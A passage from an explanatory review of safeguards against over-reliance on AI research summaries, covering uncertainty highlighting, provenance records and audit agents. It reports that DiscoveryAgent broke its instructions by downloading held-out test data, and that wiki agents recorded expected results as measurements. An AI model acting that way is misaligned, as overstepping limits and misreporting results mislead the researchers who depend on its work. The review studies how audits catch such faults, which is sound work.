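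Shaded words made people agree with the AI more often. The single score and the step-by-step scores did not, but they made people less confident in their own answers. The step-by-step scores also led people to check outside sources less, as if the scores made checking unnecessary. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, possibly because the questions were so hard.

The shading may mislead people because it measures how likely the model was to choose a word, rather than how likely the claim is to be true. In this trial, a word's uncertainty was one minus the probability that the model gave it. If the model gave "reduces" a probability of 60%, the word's uncertainty was 40%. But the other 40% might all have gone to "lowers", which would make the same claim. The model might also be almost certain to write "helps people with insomnia", and then no shading would warn readers that the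 treatment was tested only on older women.

Another method is to have the model answer several times and flag whatever changes between answers. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a technique for scoring individual passages, points out that uncertainty measured this way is lowest when the model repeats the same false claim every time. Readers may also assume that someone has checked the unflagged passages.

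The evidence on highlighting is mixed. *PaperTrail* (2026), which describes an interface for matching claims in an AI's answer about scholarly papers to their evidence, cites a laboratory study in which highlighting helped people find errors. The effect probably depends on the task, the colour scheme and the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

Safeguards that only lower trust in AI summaries may miss much of the problem. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants made choices using customer reviews and AI summaries. Most were sceptical of the summaries and preferred the reviews. But the summaries were the stronger influence about twice as often as participants ranked them as such, and they swayed even people who had marked them as unhelpful. A scientist who says they never trust AI summaries could still pick up a claim from one.

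### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

People who form their own view first can compare it with the AI's answer, which seemed to help in the experiment on judging defendants. Bo and colleagues expected a similar effect. They had everyone answer before seeing the advice, partly because they thought showing it from the start would make overreliance look worse than it is.

Neither their trial nor the one by Chanda and colleagues can measure this effect, because all participants in both trials answered first. But both show that having one's own answer gives limited protection. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, the doctor kept the right answer in only 31 of 48 cases. In the puzzle task, people were right 36% of the time alone and 46% after seeing the AI's advice. They would have reached 62% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

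Answering first is also hard to apply to a literature summary, because someone new to a field usually has no answer to give. A dermatologist can diagnose a rash before asking an AI, and almost anyone can attempt a logic puzzle. Newcomers could read one or two of the original papers first, so that they at least have the wording of a real result to compare with the summary, but the experiments did not test this.

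A related idea is to make people justify accepting AI output. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) examines the reasons people wrote before accepting or rejecting an AI's suggestions for a piece of writing. When people accepted a suggested data source, they gave vague approval as often as any specific argument. A required explanation can therefore become a formality. People who rejected the suggestions often gave concrete reasons, such as that the data fell outside the proposal's topic.

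### What a provenance record holds

All these safeguards depend on what one reader does at one moment. Research groups can also keep a record that lets anyone check a claim later. *Provenance* is the record of where a claim came from, who or what produced it, and on what evidence. For the summary of the mouse study in the first section, it might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry for "The compound slows the growth of tumours" |
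|---|---|
| Source | The mouse study, second paragraph of the results |
| Wording of the source | "The compound slowed tumour growth in mice" |
| Kind of evidence | One experiment by one laboratory |
| Writer | A language model, with its version, its instructions and the date |
| Person responsible | The scientist who asked for the summary |
| Checks | None |

An ordinary citation contains only the first entry, and usually leaves out the paragraph. The second entry would show readers that the mention of mice had been dropped, without their having to search the paper. The third would help a newcomer who found the claim in a dozen articles see that they all rest on one experiment. Kuhle's proposal to give copied papers less weight depends on this information, as did the rules that Li and colleagues used to admit claims to a shared memory.

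Two decades ago, the "Robot Scientist" project, which automated experiments on yeast genes, was already logging its hypotheses in a form that other programs could read, according to *Autonomous Research Agents*. Present-day systems are less thorough. Of the 24 working research systems in the survey, 83% came with their code, but only 38% came with a log of what the system did or the random starting values needed to repeat the run.

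### An audit of three research systems

*DiscoveryAgent* tests how much such a log helps. Its system, also called DiscoveryAgent, divides a project into rounds and lets a scientist choose the hypothesis for each one. It saves every question it asks, the resulting report and the code at that point, so a user can return to any earlier stage. An *audit agent*, an AI program that takes no part in the research, can search these records and answer questions about them.

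The developers compared DiscoveryAgent with two other systems, Kosmos and a coding agent working in a loop:

1. Each system built a program to classify stars whose brightness varies, and the developers took 50 claims from its final report.
2. They altered 25 of the 50 claims to make the results look better, and repeated this with five different selections.
3. An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol tried to find the altered claims and support its verdicts with evidence from the system's records.

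They scored the audits with *F1*, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are really altered, and recall is the share of altered claims that the auditor flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect auditor scores 1. An auditor that flags all 50 claims scores 0.67, because it has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

The auditor scored 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's records but only 0.268 with the report alone, where it missed most of the altered claims. It also missed most of them in the reports from Kosmos (0.135) and the coding agent (0.315). An altered number in a scientific report looks like any other number, so without the underlying record even a capable model has little evidence that it was changed.

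The auditor did less well with the other two systems' records than with DiscoveryAgent's, and its mistakes show why records need to be well organised. One altered claim about Kosmos raised the share of stars with data in a certain colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits noticed, because the relevant summary pointed to another file for the true value. A missing warning was harder to find than this wrong number. The coding agent had warned in its original report that it used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. When the developers removed this warning, much as a summary might drop a qualifier, all three audits missed the change, although the evidence was scattered through the records.

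A small test with people had a similar result. Eight reviewers had an hour to find errors that the developers had inserted in a paper generated from one of DiscoveryAgent's projects. The four who had only the paper and the code found an average of 0.25 inserted errors each, while the four who also had the full record and an AI audit agent to search it found an average of 3.5. This second group reported 33 problems, of which 14 matched an inserted error. The other 19 may have been real faults or false alarms. The test doesn't show how much of the difference between the groups came from the record and how much from the audit agent.

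The audit agent also found a problem that nobody had planted. In a project on proteins, DiscoveryAgent had violated its instructions by downloading the data set aside for its final test. The audit agent traced some suspicious predictions to this download and identified the round when it happened. The developers went back to the end of round five, tightened the restrictions and ran the later rounds again. A scientific field can rarely go back and redo its work this way. When a journal retracts a paper, nobody automatically reruns the studies that relied on it.

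The developers point out that the audits check whether claims agree with the records, not whether they are true. If a faulty instrument gave the wrong brightness for a star, the record and the report would contain the same error, and the claim would pass. The developers designed both the system and the test, so an outside group might find a smaller advantage.

### A wiki that keeps its mistakes

*Beyond Memory* (Saboia Moreira and Sweet, 2026) describes a wiki that people and AI agents write together as a shared record for everyday research. Coding agents usually forget a project between sessions, so the wiki serves as the project's memory. Every entry in its log names the person and the agent responsible. Links between pages can state their purpose, for example that one page supports or criticises another.

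In a two-author project, the wiki listed two experiments as having each answered all 20 of their questions. A later audit found evidence-based answers to only 14 questions in one experiment and 12 in the other. The AI agents had entered expected results as if they were measurements. After the authors fixed the problem, each experiment had evidence-based answers to 18 questions.

An error can arise even when every source is accurate and has been read correctly. For example, an agent may write "the method should cover all 20 questions" in a plan, and someone may later take the number for a result. Greenberg found human authors doing much the same when they cited a hypothesis as a fact. To prevent this, Saboia Moreira and Sweet's template includes a checklist that agents must complete before they save anything. They must take every number from a program's actual output, say which data it covers,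 and report failures truthfully.

By convention, nobody deletes old claims from the wiki, so a reader can see that the figure was 20, then 14, then 18, and why it changed. Another wiki project that the paper describes replaces outdated claims with newer ones. Keeping old claims helps people avoid repeating a failed approach, but it also leaves false statements where a hurried reader or an AI agent could pick them up. The shared-memory experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that this risk is smaller when the correction is next to the error.

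The case shows that an audit of a shared record can catch a serious error in real work, but not how often this happens, because the template's creators wrote the study and it had no comparison group. The project's data are also private, so outsiders cannot repeat the audit.

### What each safeguard can catch

The trials did not compare how well the safeguards handle an invented source, a broadened claim and an error that all models share. The table below is an inference from how each one works:

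| Safeguard | Invented source | Broadened claim | Error that all models share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to sources | Yes, if the reader opens the link | Only if the reader compares the wording closely | Yes, if the source is right and the reader opens it |
| Confidence scores and highlighting | Sometimes | Rarely, because the wording is ordinary | Rarely, because the model is confident |
| Ratings by several models | Often, if they can search for the source | Perhaps, if they see the original text | No |
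| Answering first | No | Only if the reader knows the evidence | Only if the reader knows the right answer |
| Provenance record with an audit | Yes | Yes, if it includes the source's wording | Yes, if the evidence contradicts the error and the auditor notices |

Invented sources are the easiest of the three problems to find. Automatic reference checks can catch many of them before publication, but don't help with the other two.

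To catch a broadened claim, someone has to compare it with the source and notice what is missing. People seldom do this, but AI models may be able to do more of it. The models in Zyskind's study rejected most wrong descriptions of earlier papers when they had to check each one separately. A research group could therefore have a model compare each claim in a summary with the source's wording, if the record includes that wording.

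A false belief that the models share is harder to catch, because asking another model doesn't help. Checking a source can expose the mistake, but if the error began in the published literature, even a complete provenance record will lead back to papers that repeat it. A search through the record might then show how few of those papers contain data, but somebody would still have to do an experiment to test the belief.

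### From one reader to a community

Safeguards that help a single reader only a little could matter more in a group. In the Theta experiment, links without an explanation lowered acceptance of a wrong answer from 78.2% to 68.2%. If five people judge separately, the chance that all of them accept the mistake falls by half:

- without links: 0.782⁵ ≈ 29%
- with links: 0.682⁵ ≈ 15%

The group would then have an 85% chance of including at least one person who rejected the error, compared with 71% without links. This helps only if that person tells the others and they listen. These figures also hold only if the five people judge independently. If they all open the same link and find a source that seems to support the error, they may all accept it.

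The readers in these trials worked alone and did not pass on what they had accepted, so the trials can't show whether a safeguard stops a false belief from spreading. A more direct test could use groups of scientists and a small, invented literature. Researchers would give every group AI summaries with one planted error, and half the groups would also get links to the exact passages behind each claim. Each group would discuss the summaries and write a review for the next group to read along with new summaries.

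After several rounds, the researchers would count how many people believed the planted error and how many had come to doubt a true claim. To avoid another bixonimania, they would need to keep the texts offline and explain the deception to everyone afterwards.
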